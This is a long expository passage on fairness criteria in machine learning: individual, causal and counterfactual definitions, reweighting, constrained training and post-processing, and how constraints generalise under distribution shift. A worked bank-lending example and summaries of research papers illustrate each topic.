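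The condition also limits the gap between groups. If two applicants' chances can differ by at most 0.6, the approval rates of A and B can differ by at most 15 percentage points, compared with 25 under the bank's own rule. Dwork and colleagues prove that in general the largest possible gap equals the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the average distance people would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's.

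When the groups are far apart, individual fairness permits almost complete exclusion. In an example from the same paper, a protected group makes up 10% of the population, and the distance measure sorts everyone into two clusters by something like credit score. The low cluster contains 90% of the protected group and 10% of everyone else. A lender that dislikes the group can show the low cluster an insulting advert that drives customers away. The lender then loses most of the protected group and keeps most of its other customers, while still treating similar people identically.

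### Who decides which people are similar

The 2,000 applicants form almost two million pairs, and somebody has to provide a distance for each. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) suggests comparing job applicants by education and job experience. Dwork and colleagues consider asking a panel of experts about some pairs and estimating the rest. Even if every distance were known, a lender couldn't guarantee from a sample that the condition holds for every pair in the population. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) therefore allows a small amount of slack and proposes a weaker guarantee that a lender can prove.

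A deeper objection is that choosing the distance measure $d$ already requires the moral judgement that the formula was supposed to replace. Suppose a university admits an applicant with a test score of 700 and rejects one with 650 who went to a much poorer school. If distance is the difference in scores, the two may be far enough apart to justify this. Dwork and colleagues note that one rationale for affirmative action is that scores miss potential left undeveloped by unequal access to resources. On that view, the strongest students from each background are similar, and the university has treated similar people differently. The same decision can therefore satisfy or violate the formula, depending on $d$.

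Dwork and colleagues accept that finding the measure is among the hardest parts of their proposal. They reply that institutions already use such measures but usually keep them out of public view. Lenders, for example, rely on credit scores, and colleges combine grades with test results. They want the measure to be public and open to continual revision, and they expect a regulator or civil rights organisation to propose it, rather than the company that profits from the decisions. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions Christina Ilvento's alternative of deriving the measure from a human arbiter's judgements.

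The formula for individual fairness can't determine who counts as similar. Group criteria also depend on a view of similarity, but less visibly. Separation compares people with the same recorded outcome, and sufficiency compares people with the same score. A bank that adopts either criterion has decided which applicants are alike, usually without asking anyone whether that is the right comparison.

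## Causal and counterfactual definitions of fairness

Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration depend only on a table of groups, scores and outcomes, but different causal processes can produce the same table. Suppose a credit agency supplies the scores in the lending example.

In the first world, as in the multicalibration example, the high scorers are the people who save regularly. Members of A earn more, so more of them save. Savers in both groups repay more often because they can draw on their savings in a bad month.

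In the second world, saving doesn't matter. Reliable people repay and unreliable people default. Half of A and 35% of B are reliable. The agency's staff can judge reliability, though imperfectly, and they are prejudiced against B. They give the high score to 80% of reliable people in A but 57% of those in B, and to 20% of unreliable people in A but 8% of those in B.

Both worlds produce exactly the table of 2,000 applicants, so every criterion computed from the table gives the same result in both. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) use a pair of scenarios from Hardt and colleagues to prove more generally that the joint statistics of group, features, outcome and score can't always determine whether the group influences the score in an objectionable way, even for the most accurate possible score.

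The second world depends on a coincidence, because the staff's prejudice has to be exactly strong enough that high scorers repay equally often in both groups. Analysts often assume that such coincidences don't happen, which would rule this world out. But an agency that calibrated its scores within each group would create the coincidence deliberately, and Kilbertus and colleagues note that such exact balancing arises naturally when people design predictors.

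### Observing a value and setting it

To tell the worlds apart, an analyst has to make assumptions about causes. A causal graph states them by drawing an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second:

- **First world:** group → saving → repayment, and saving → score.
- **Second world:** group → reliability → repayment, reliability → score, and group → score.

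A structural equation model adds an equation for each variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and some random noise. To predict the effect of setting a variable to a chosen value, the analyst replaces its equation with that value and recomputes everything downstream. The notation for setting $Z$ to $z$ is $do(Z = z)$.

Setting a value is different from observing it. In Tschantz's parole example, the share of prisoners predicted to be safe who avoid reconviction measures the model's accuracy. The share of all prisoners who would avoid it if the board set every prediction to "safe" shows what would happen if the board released everyone. The same difference appears in the version of the river example where the side people live on doesn't affect repayment within either group. In that version, 47% of people observed living in the north repay. If the bank could move all 2,000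 applicants north, 42.5% would repay, the same as now, because moving house doesn't change anyone's group.

### Proxies and resolving variables

Kilbertus and colleagues use this operation to define proxy discrimination. Their proxies are observable consequences of the protected attribute, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home, that people think should not affect the decision. They separate the proxy from the attribute because an experimenter can change a name on a form but can't change someone's race. A score $R$ shows no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy $Z$ to any value leaves the distribution of scores unchanged:

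$$P(R \mid do(Z = z)) = P(R \mid do(Z = z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

In the linear case, another feature $X$ depends on the proxy with weight $b$ and also on the group $S$ and on noise $N$, and the score is a weighted sum of the two features:

$$X = aS + bZ + N, \qquad R = uZ + vX.$$

Setting $Z$ to $z$ and substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$R = (u + vb)\,z + v(aS + N).$$

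The score stops depending on $z$ only if $u = -vb$, which makes it $v(X - bZ)$.

Suppose $Z$ is 1 for people who live south of the river, and living there lowers annual income $X$ by $4,000 because jobs are far away. If the score gives 2 points per $1,000 of income, then $b = -4$, $v = 2$ and $u = 8$, so the bank must add 8 points for a southern address. Deleting the address would leave southerners 8 points worse off. Deleting a proxy is enough only when it doesn't affect any other feature.

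The bank can't find $b$ by comparing average incomes alone. Suppose members of B also earn $10,000 less than members of A for reasons unrelated to where they live. Members of B make up 80% of southerners and 20% of northerners, so the average incomes of the two sides differ by 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10 thousand dollars. If the bank mistook this difference for the effect of the address, it would add 20 points instead of 8.

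Even after the right correction, members of B score 20 points lower on average because of the remaining income gap. The definition permits this because it rules out only influence that passes through a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the benevolent viewpoint. They contrast it with a sceptical viewpoint, in which every path from the attribute to the score is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, which is a variable that the attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory.

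Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants did. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and within departments they did about as well as men or slightly better. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the overall gap is not a sign of discrimination. Likewise, someone who accepts saving as a resolving variable will find nothing wrong with the score in the first world but will object to it in the second, where an arrow runs directly from group to score. Someone who thinks A's higher earnings are unjust may not accept saving as resolving, and the graph can't settle that disagreement.

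### Counterfactual fairness

A test of averages can miss discrimination if changing the attribute would help half the population and hurt the other half equally. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, therefore ask about each individual. A score is counterfactually fair if a person's score would have had the same distribution had they belonged to the other group:

$$P(R_{S \leftarrow s}(U) = r \mid X = x, S = s) = P(R_{S \leftarrow s'}(U) = r \mid X = x, S = s).$$

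$U$ stands for background factors that the attribute doesn't affect, and the arrows show which group the calculation assigns the person to. In one of their examples, a car insurer believes that aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a preference for red is $X = 2S + U$, where $S$ is 1 for members of the group and $U$ is aggressiveness. For a member with $X = 5$, the test has three steps:

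1. Infer the background factors from what is known about the person. Here $U = 5 - 2 = 3$.
2. Change the attribute from $S = 1$ to $S = 0$.
3. Recompute everything downstream. The preference for red would have been 3.

If race were changed, a price based on $X$ alone would fall from 5 units to 3, so it isn't counterfactually fair, even though it ignores race. A price based on $X - 2S$ would stay at 3 units, but it has to use race to subtract race's effect.

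In this example, an ordinary regression on both $X$ and $S$ gives the fair price, because race has no effect on accidents. If prejudiced employers make members of one group more likely to lose their jobs and default on loans, even a perfect prediction of default fails the test. Kusner and colleagues accept this result, because they don't want a lender to pass on the effects of other people's prejudice.

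"Counterfactual Fairness" (Kusner et al., 2017) tests its method on survey data from 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, college grades and entrance-test scores. The researchers thought race and sex had affected all the grades and scores, so their fair models couldn't use any of them directly. One fair model inferred a hidden quantity called "knowledge" for each student. The other used the part of each student's college grades and test scores that race and sex didn't predict. Their prediction errors were 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that left out only race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything. When the researchers changed students' race in the causal model, the predictions of the two comparison models shifted. Changing sex made little difference, because in the fitted model it hardly affected college grades or test scores. These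 results assume that the causal model is correct.

### What the data can't show

Because nobody observes the same person in both groups, different causal models can fit the same data. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, points out that a model in which changing the protected attribute shifts everyone's features by the same amount can fit exactly as well as one in which the shift varies from person to person. No experiment can distinguish the two models, yet a score can be counterfactually fair under one and unfair under the other. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, thinks some untestable assumptions are unavoidable and suggests reporting a range of answers.

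The data can also contradict the usual assumptions. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, observe that almost all of these models treat the attribute as if it were randomly assigned. That is roughly true of birth sex in a whole population, but law school applicants are a selected group. The assumption implies that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have had the same characteristics as the women who applied. In the 1950s, many of those men would not have gone to college if they had been born female.

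Fawkes and colleagues also imagine an applicant whose disability halves their study time but who still gets good enough grades to apply. This person is probably exceptional, yet the usual model would compare them to an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that a fair score can combine the grades the applicant would have had with and without the disability. If the disability never improves anyone's grades, this applicant will score at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same actual grades. The reply works only by adding an assumption to the causal model, and Silva agrees that selection is a serious problem.

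### Allowing some paths and blocking others

Counterfactual fairness blocks every path from the attribute to the decision, including paths people may consider legitimate. Path-specific fairness blocks only the paths an analyst names. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) illustrates path-specific fairness with college admissions. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores, and preparation also affects test scores. A college may accept differences in preparation but object to the direct path from opportunities to test scores, because that path may reflect coaching or cultural bias in the test.

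To test this, the analyst changes race only along the objectionable path. Suppose an applicant's test score of 80 is the sum of 20 points from opportunities and 60 from preparation. If the applicant were of another race, opportunities would contribute 30 points and preparation 70. Changing race everywhere raises the score to 100. Changing it only along the objectionable path, through opportunities, raises the score to 90, because preparation stays at 60. The admissions policy is path-specifically fair if applicants like this one would be admitted at the same rate with the recomputed scores as with their real ones.

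### Worse for everyone?

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies meeting these definitions are almost always worse for every decision-maker than some other available policy. "Almost always" is a technical term here and excludes only exceptional distributions of applicants. The proof assumes that decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on who is worth admitting at all, but give different weights to diversity. It also assumes that places are limited and that there are no large clusters of equally valuable applicants. In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, a college could have had both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group by dropping the constraint. The same result holds for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem isn't limited to causal definitions.

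Counterfactual fairness can even require a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance of a loan. Suppose that in the lending example, some applicants at each score would have had the same score in the other group, and others would have had the other score. Let $q$ be the highest chance of a loan for any combination of group and score. Fairness requires $q$ to equal the average chance across the scores that applicants with that combination would have had in the other group. No chance exceeds $q$, so both scores in the other group must also have a chance of $q$. The same argument, starting from the other group, shows that both scores in the first group have a chance of $q$ too.

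If the bank makes 750 loans by lottery, B gets 375 and about 319 borrowers repay. If the bank instead lends to 350 high scorers in A, all 250 high scorers in B and 150 low scorers in B, then B gets 400 loans and 510 borrowers repay. This is better for anyone who cares about repayment and about lending to B. But A gets 25 fewer loans, and the theorem leaves out people who object to being treated differently because of their group. The result shows that the constraint is a poor way to achieve those two goals, but not that it is a poor account of fairness.

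The lottery argument fails if changing groups would shift everyone's score by the same amount, as in the red car example. The bank can then set the two groups' thresholds that amount apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform shifts are rare. But as Silva points out, no experiment could distinguish a uniform shift from a varying one, so whether counterfactual fairness allows a sensible policy or only a lottery depends on an assumption that nobody can test.

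### Is it just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that causal modeling adds little. If the background factors are independent of group membership, a score that depends only on them has the same distribution in both groups, so counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Silva agrees about this basic case but not about path-specific versions.

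The dispute is mainly about the converse. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity, declare its output to be the person's background factor, and predict that same value whichever group the person belongs to. The result is counterfactually fair by construction. But the bank that approved half of A by score and a random half of B also satisfies parity, and a high scorer in A who was certain of a loan would have had only a 50% chance in B. The construction avoids this by treating approval as a background factor that the applicant would have kept in the other group.

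Silva objects that a background factor has to represent a real cause, and gives a less contrived counterexample. Suppose a bank scores applicants by how their income compares with other incomes in their own group. Both groups then have the same distribution of scores. The scoring is counterfactually fair if everyone would keep the same relative position in the other group, but not if some would rise and others fall. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness under a causal model fixed in advance, and their theorem concerns an analyst who is free to choose the model. It therefore shows how easily a careless analyst can claim counterfactual fairness, but it doesn't show that the two definitions are the same.

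### Whether race and sex can be causes

Lily Hu's claim that some supposed proxies are part of race itself also poses a problem for causal models. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) criticizes the assumption of modularity, which is that an analyst can change one causal mechanism in a graph while leaving the others as they were. Under this assumption, a graph with an arrow from sex to choice of department implies that sex is separate from that choice and would keep its meaning and its other effects if the arrow were removed.

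Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare causal graphs of sex to a graph in which being Catholic causes people to attend Mass. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, modularity would require "Catholic" to mean the same as before. But attending Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. They argue that the expectation that men do mathematics and women don't is likewise part of what sex is as a social category. Discrimination by sex is also worse than a private dislike of attached earlobes because sex affects so much else in people's lives. If an analyst removes those effects to isolate the "direct effect" of sex, what remains no longer explains why discrimination is wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want diagrams of what makes up a social category, so that people can debate which ways of acting on it are wrong.

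One way to avoid the question of what it would mean to change someone's race is to change only what the decision-maker perceives. In one experiment, researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. This method works well for auditing a particular decision, but counterfactual fairness also requires knowing what a loan applicant's income would have been after a lifetime in another group, which changing the name on the application doesn't reveal. Kusner and colleagues instead treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once.

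*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) accepts that social facts make up race but argues that race can still be a cause. Suppose a bird pecks at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, we can correctly explain this by saying that the object is crimson or that it is red. Changing the object from red to blue requires changing its exact shade, but its redness is still a cause of the pecking. The paper proposes that race relates to names, neighbourhoods and schooling as red relates to its shades. On this view, changing race means changing these constituents, and the modeller has to specify what they are.

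The simplest version requires all the constituents that count as the same race to have the same effect, as all shades of red do for the bird. A lender might react strongly to an address and not at all to a name, so Mossé and colleagues also allow approximate versions. More importantly, someone still has to decide which features count as constituents of race. A lender that marks down applicants from certain zip codes discriminates directly by race if neighbourhood is one of those features, and at most indirectly if it isn't.

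## How a criterion is built into a model

To make a model meet its chosen fairness criterion, a bank can change the training data (pre-processing), the objective that training minimises (in-processing), or the decisions it makes from the finished scores (post-processing). Removing proxies from the features is one kind of pre-processing. The methods below mostly aim at demographic parity or equalized odds, which don't require a causal model.

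### Reweighting the data

Reweighting leaves every feature and label as it is but makes some past cases count for more in training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, study the standard version, by Kamiran and Calders. A case from group $s$ with outcome $y$ gets the weight

$$w(s,y) = \frac{P(S=s)\,P(Y=y)}{P(S=s,\,Y=y)}.$$

Each case's weight is the share of cases that would have its group and outcome if the two were independent, divided by the share that actually do. In the lending example, the weights are 0.85 for A's repayers, 1.15 for A's defaulters, 1.21 for B's repayers and 0.88 for B's defaulters. In the weighted data, 42.5% of each group repays.

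Equal base rates in the data don't guarantee equal decisions. Suppose the bank retrains on the weighted data, using its old score and the group as features. High scorers now get 0.75 in A and 0.85 in B, and low scorers get 0.16 in A and 0.26 in B. With a threshold of 0.5, every decision stays the same, because reweighting changes decisions only for people near the threshold and this example has none.

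Ionescu and colleagues simulated data that did include such people. They drew 3,000 samples of 10,000 people and trained models to predict an event that happened to 10% of one group and between 7% and 13.5% of the other. Reweighting a logistic regression roughly halved the gap in positive predictions between the groups and hardly changed overall accuracy. But when the group with the higher event rate was a 20% minority, the share of its cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. The groups' miss rates became more similar, but about three quarters of that change came from missing more cases in the minority.

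Reweighting harms small groups most because it moves each group's predictions towards the overall base rate, which is closer to the larger group's rate. The simulated labels were accurate, but if the records had left out many of one group's real cases, the same adjustment might have corrected an error.

### Putting a price on violations

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, build the criterion into training. They first write it as a list of inequalities. For demographic parity, each group's approval rate may differ from the overall rate by at most a small slack $\varepsilon$:

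$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s) - P(\hat{Y}=1) \le \varepsilon, \qquad P(\hat{Y}=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s) \le \varepsilon.$$

Equalized odds has the same form, with separate inequalities for people who repay and people who default. Predictive parity doesn't fit this form because it concerns the people the model approves, and that group changes whenever the model does.

Each inequality $k$ then gets a price $\lambda_k \ge 0$. If $v_k$ is its left-hand side, training minimises

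$$\text{error} + \sum_k \lambda_k\,(v_k - \varepsilon).$$

At fixed prices, this is an ordinary training problem in which some people's mistakes cost more than others', so any learning method that accepts weighted examples can solve it. The algorithm alternates between training and adjusting the prices:

1. Start with prices that cancel out, so that the first model is the ordinary one.
2. Measure how far the model violates each inequality.
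3. Raise the prices of the violated inequalities relative to the others, and retrain.
4. Repeat until neither retraining nor changing the prices would improve the result by more than a set tolerance. Keep all the models trained along the way.

In the lending example, the penalties for demographic parity reduce to a single number $\delta$, which is added to the expected error of every approval in A and subtracted from that of every approval in B. Approving a high scorer in A is a mistake 20% of the time and refusing one is a mistake 80% of the time, so the model approves high scorers in A as long as $\delta$ is below 0.6, the difference between the two rates. By the same arithmetic, it approves low scorers in B once $\delta$ is above 0.6.

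| Surcharge $\delta$ | Approval rate in A | Approval rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 50% | 25% |
| Above 0.6 | 0% | 100% |

Neither row has equal approval rates. When the surcharge rises past 0.6, the retrained model favours B far too much, so the surcharge falls again and the cycle repeats. One rule favours A by 25 points and the other favours B by 100, so the gaps cancel out on average when the algorithm produces the first rule four times as often as the second.

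The result is therefore a randomised classifier, which picks one of the trained models at random for each applicant. In this example, it uses the ordinary rule with probability 80% and the other rule with probability 20%. It approves 40% of each group and classifies 72.5% of applicants correctly. The only non-random rules based on score and group that achieve parity approve everyone or no one, and the better of these classifies only 57.5% correctly.

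When scores take more distinct values, a deterministic rule can come much closer to parity. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version of their method that tries a grid of penalty weights and returns a single model, though that model may be less accurate or violate the criterion slightly. The grid becomes too large to search when there are several groups.

In tests on four datasets, the main method generally matched or beat reweighting, post-processing and a method that changes some labels. Reweighting often left a substantial disparity, while post-processing removed it but sometimes made more errors.

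### Adjusting the decisions

Hardt and colleagues change how the bank uses the model's scores without changing the model itself. Their method needs only each applicant's score and group. It plots each group's false positive rate and true positive rate as a point on a graph. The bank's decisions put group A at (20%, 80%) and group B at (7.7%, 57.1%). Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point.

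The bank can change a group's true and false positive rates with a lottery. Refusing some high scorers at random lowers both rates, and approving some low scorers at random raises both. But a lottery can't make B's rates match A's. To approve 80% of B's repayers, the bank would have to approve so many low scorers that 57% of B's defaulters would also get loans, a larger share than in A. A lottery can't make A's rates match B's either, because lowering A's true positive rate to B's 57.1% would leave A's false positive rate at 14.3%, still higher than B's.

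The best point that both can reach is between these two. If the bank refuses some of A's high scorers at random, A's true positive rate remains four times its false positive rate. If it approves a share $q$ of B's low scorers, B's rates become

$$\text{TPR} = \tfrac{4}{7} + \tfrac{3}{7}q, \qquad \text{FPR} = \tfrac{1}{13} + \tfrac{12}{13}q.$$

Setting the first equal to four times the second gives $q = 8/99$, or about 8%. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 20/33 and a false positive rate of 5/33. To give A these rates, the bank approves A's high scorers with probability 25/33, or about 76%.

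| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 400 | 303 | 200 | 212 |
| Defaulters approved | 100 | 76 | 50 | 98 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60.6% | 57.1% | 60.6% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 15.2% | 7.7% | 15.2% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 37.9% | 25% | 31.1% |

Accuracy falls from 80% to about 74.5%. About 97 creditworthy members of A lose their loans, while 12 creditworthy members of B gain one. Hardt and colleagues point out that equalized odds limits every group to what the bank can achieve for the group it predicts worst. They see this as an advantage, because the bank can recover the lost accuracy by learning to predict that group better.

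Equal opportunity reduces accuracy less but helps B even less. The most accurate way to meet it is to leave B's decisions unchanged and approve only five sevenths of A's high scorers. Both true positive rates are then 57.1%, accuracy is 75.7%, and nobody in B is better off. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many object to it.

Real scores usually take many values, so equal opportunity needs only one threshold per group. Equalized odds may need two, with a lottery for everyone who scores between them, though a small tolerance can make the lottery unnecessary. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) give an example where allowing the rates to differ by 5 percentage points is enough.

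### Training or post-processing?

Researchers disagree about whether post-processing gives up too much accuracy. Hardt and colleagues proved that it is nearly optimal when the original scores are close to the best possible ones. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) shows that it can otherwise be far from optimal and concludes that the criterion has to be part of training.

Cruz and Hardt trained about 11,000 models on six datasets to see which result matters in practice. They argue that earlier comparisons were skewed in two ways. Some methods started from better models than others, and researchers usually required post-processing to satisfy equalized odds exactly but allowed other methods to violate it slightly. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt removed the constraint from each trained model by choosing new thresholds for accuracy alone. They then took the most accurate model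 and post-processed it to every level of disparity. It matched or beat all the other models at every level, including those trained with Agarwal and colleagues' method.

This evidence is strong for tables of census and survey data, but Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate starting model came from a fairness method, so such methods can still help by producing better scores. Post-processing also requires the bank to know each applicant's group when it decides, which the law may not allow. Agarwal and colleagues' method needs group membership only for training, as long as the model doesn't use it as a feature.

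### A test in eight settings

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied ThresholdOptimizer, a post-processing tool from the open-source Fairlearn toolkit, in eight evaluations. Each evaluation used two or three common types of model with standard settings. The table shows the results for one type, gradient boosting. It gives the largest gap between any two groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points, before and after the tool imposed demographic parity.

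| Data | Groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, race included as a feature | race | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| Law school, race left out | race | 34.2 | 1.4 |
| Health survey | race | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Student maths results | sex | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| COMPAS | race | 85.7 | 57.1 |
| Folktables | race | 30.2 | 37.3 |
| Consumer loans | income band | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Farm loans | type of business | 0.9 | 3.1 |

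Across all 21 combinations of model and evaluation, the constraint narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap began above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap began below 5 points. The two law school evaluations use the same records, so there are only seven sources of data. Counting these records once changes the first result to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12.

The five failures among the large gaps seem to be mostly measurement problems. Four were in COMPAS and Folktables, where tiny groups determined the result. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla ignored groups of fewer than 30 people, the constraint narrowed the gap for all six models on these two datasets. In Folktables, the gap for gradient boosting then fell from 30.2 points to 7.8.

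The fifth failure was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the student data. It had fitted its training records perfectly, so thresholds chosen on those records worked badly for new students, and the gap grew from 23.5 points to 36.3. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the gap shrank to 0.7 points. But separate records gave smaller improvements for the other two types of model.

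The evidence that constraints harm nearly fair models is weaker. It comes from four cases in two lending datasets, and one of the three increases was only from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The tool also chose its thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy among positives and among negatives, whereas the original models used the standard threshold. On the farm loans, gradient boosting originally predicted default for about 2% of borrowers and afterwards for 16% to 19%, although only 5% defaulted. A model that flags 2% of people is likely to have a small gap between groups, so the switch to balanced accuracy may explain much of the increase. Narla acknowledges that the study can't separate this effect from that of the constraints.

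The same problem affects the accuracy losses, which ranged from almost nothing to 15.9 percentage points. On the consumer loans, gradient boosting had flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. The constrained model flagged them at nearly equal rates, but it did so by predicting default for about 40% of the borrowers in each quarter, twice the actual default rate. Narla recommends measuring the gap before imposing a constraint and monitoring it afterwards.

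### Whether the constraint holds for new people

A model can meet a criterion on its training data but violate it on new people from the same population. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for most kinds of model, the likely extra violation for a group shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of its members in the training data. Halving the extra violation therefore takes four times as many people from that group.

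Constraints on small groups can generalize poorly in practice too. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) describes a constrained model that did much better than an unconstrained one on the Adult training data but no better on the test data. One of its constraints depended on only 345 positive examples from Black people. Another task had 16 constraints for different regions, some with very little data. Its constraint violations ranged from 0 to 0.095 in training but from 0.075 to 0.19 on test data. On larger datasets, training and test violations were much closer.

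Measurements of fairness also vary a lot between samples, as *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) found by repeatedly training models on samples of 1,000 people from a credit dataset. One remedy is to train the model on one dataset and use another to set the penalties for violating the constraints, so that the penalties reflect violations on data the model hasn't fitted. In the experiments of *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), this made constraints hold better on new data.

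More data doesn't close the gap between groups when a fairness constraint applies to a predicted outcome instead of the real one. Osei (2026), in *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines*, studied how to divide a limited budget so that two groups receive equal benefit per person. The planner doesn't know the real benefit in advance, so they can equalise only the predicted benefit. In a test on census data with income as the benefit, about 34% of the original gap in real benefit remained in California and 36% in Texas, even though the predicted benefits were equal. In simulations, larger samples made the remaining gap less variable but no smaller on average.

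### Whether it holds in a changed population

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) show in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that a model meets demographic parity exactly when its overall approval rate stays the same however the mix of groups changes, provided that the makeup of each group stays the same. More applicants from B would therefore not break parity.

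A change in base rates can break it. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider what happens when a group's base rate changes but its repayers and defaulters each have the same mix of features as before. The true and false positive rates then stay the same, so equalized odds still holds. The approval rate, however, depends on the base rate $p$:

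$$\text{approval rate} = p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}.$$

The randomised rule that approved 40% of each group has a true positive rate of 64% and a false positive rate of 16% in A. If a recession cuts A's repayment rate from 50% to 40%, the approval rate in A falls to 35.2%, while in B it remains 40%. Predictive parity can fail in the same way. The bank can restore demographic parity by resetting its thresholds on new applicants, even before it knows whether they will repay. In a simulation by Asiaee and Aryan, doing this cut the gap in approval rates from 10.6 to about 2 percentage points, but raised the violation of equalized odds from 2.9 to about 15.

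Equalized odds continues to hold only if the base rate changes in this way. Suppose A's repayment rate falls to 40% because fewer of its members save, while savers still repay four times in five. Only a third of A then gets a high score, including 267 of A's 400 repayers. The lottery that gave both groups a true positive rate of 60.6% now gives A a rate of about 50.5%. The scores are still calibrated, but equalized odds no longer holds. A bank that sees only the new base rate can't tell which kind of change has happened.

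Real populations can change in both ways at once. Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, predicted crime rates in Bristol's electoral wards and tried to make the errors similar in wards with different racial and religious make-up. They tested four methods, including reweighting, and counted a result as effective if it narrowed the gap in errors by more than 25%. Six results were effective when they split the data at random, but only three were when they trained on 2016 to 2021 and tested on 2022. These are small numbers from one city, but a random split hides the changes a deployed model would face.

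*Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) reports a similar decline in medical data. The researchers tested an adversarial method meant to make a model's error rates independent of age. When they added no shift in the age pattern, the error rates still changed by about 22% per decade of age. Under the strongest shift they tested, the rates changed by 32% per decade, close to the result for a model with no fairness method.

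## Using the protected attribute to make a model fair

Almost every test and constraint so far requires knowing each person's group, which fairness through unawareness keeps out of the data. If the bank in the lending example never records anyone's group, it can't find out that it approves 50% of group A and 25% of group B, let alone narrow the gap.

The bank could use group membership at three stages. In an audit, an analyst compares decisions across groups, but the model never receives the group data. In training, the algorithm uses past borrowers' groups, but the finished model doesn't use a new applicant's, as in Agarwal and colleagues' method. When deciding on a loan, the bank treats groups A and B differently, as in Hardt and colleagues' method. This last use is the most controversial, because the bank can openly deny someone a loan based on their group. Using the attribute only in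 training looks like a reasonable compromise.

### Long-haired men and short-haired women

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) found that this compromise can backfire. They simulated 2,000 job candidates, about half of them women, and employers who had always hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women five, so employers had hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring.

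The researchers then trained a model to hire men and women at similar rates, using sex in training but not as an input. The model couldn't add points for being a woman, so it added points for long hair. Hiring rates came out nearly equal, but the model rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience and hired several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

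The same thing can happen in the lending example. Suppose the bank wants equal approval rates while still making 750 loans, and it can see which side of the river applicants live on but not their group. As before, 800 members of A and 200 of B live in the north, and the rest live in the south. Assume that within each group, scores are unrelated to where people live. The bank can equalise the rates by refusing a random 37% of northern high scorers and approving a random 24% of southern low scorers. About 19 high scorers in B lose their loans because they live in the north, and about 24 low scorers in A gain loans because they live in the south.

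If the bank could see group membership, it would refuse 125 of A's high scorers and approve 125 of B's low scorers. Nobody in B would lose a loan, and the bank would classify 72.5% of applicants correctly instead of 70%.

Lipton and colleagues prove that setting a separate threshold for each group is the most accurate way to limit a gap in approval rates. Narrowing the gap means approving more people in the disadvantaged group or refusing more in the other, and this reduces accuracy least when those people are closest to the threshold. Separate thresholds select exactly these people. A model that isn't given the group has to select people partly by how typical of a group their other features are. If those features reveal the attribute completely, the model can infer it and in effect treat the groups differently.

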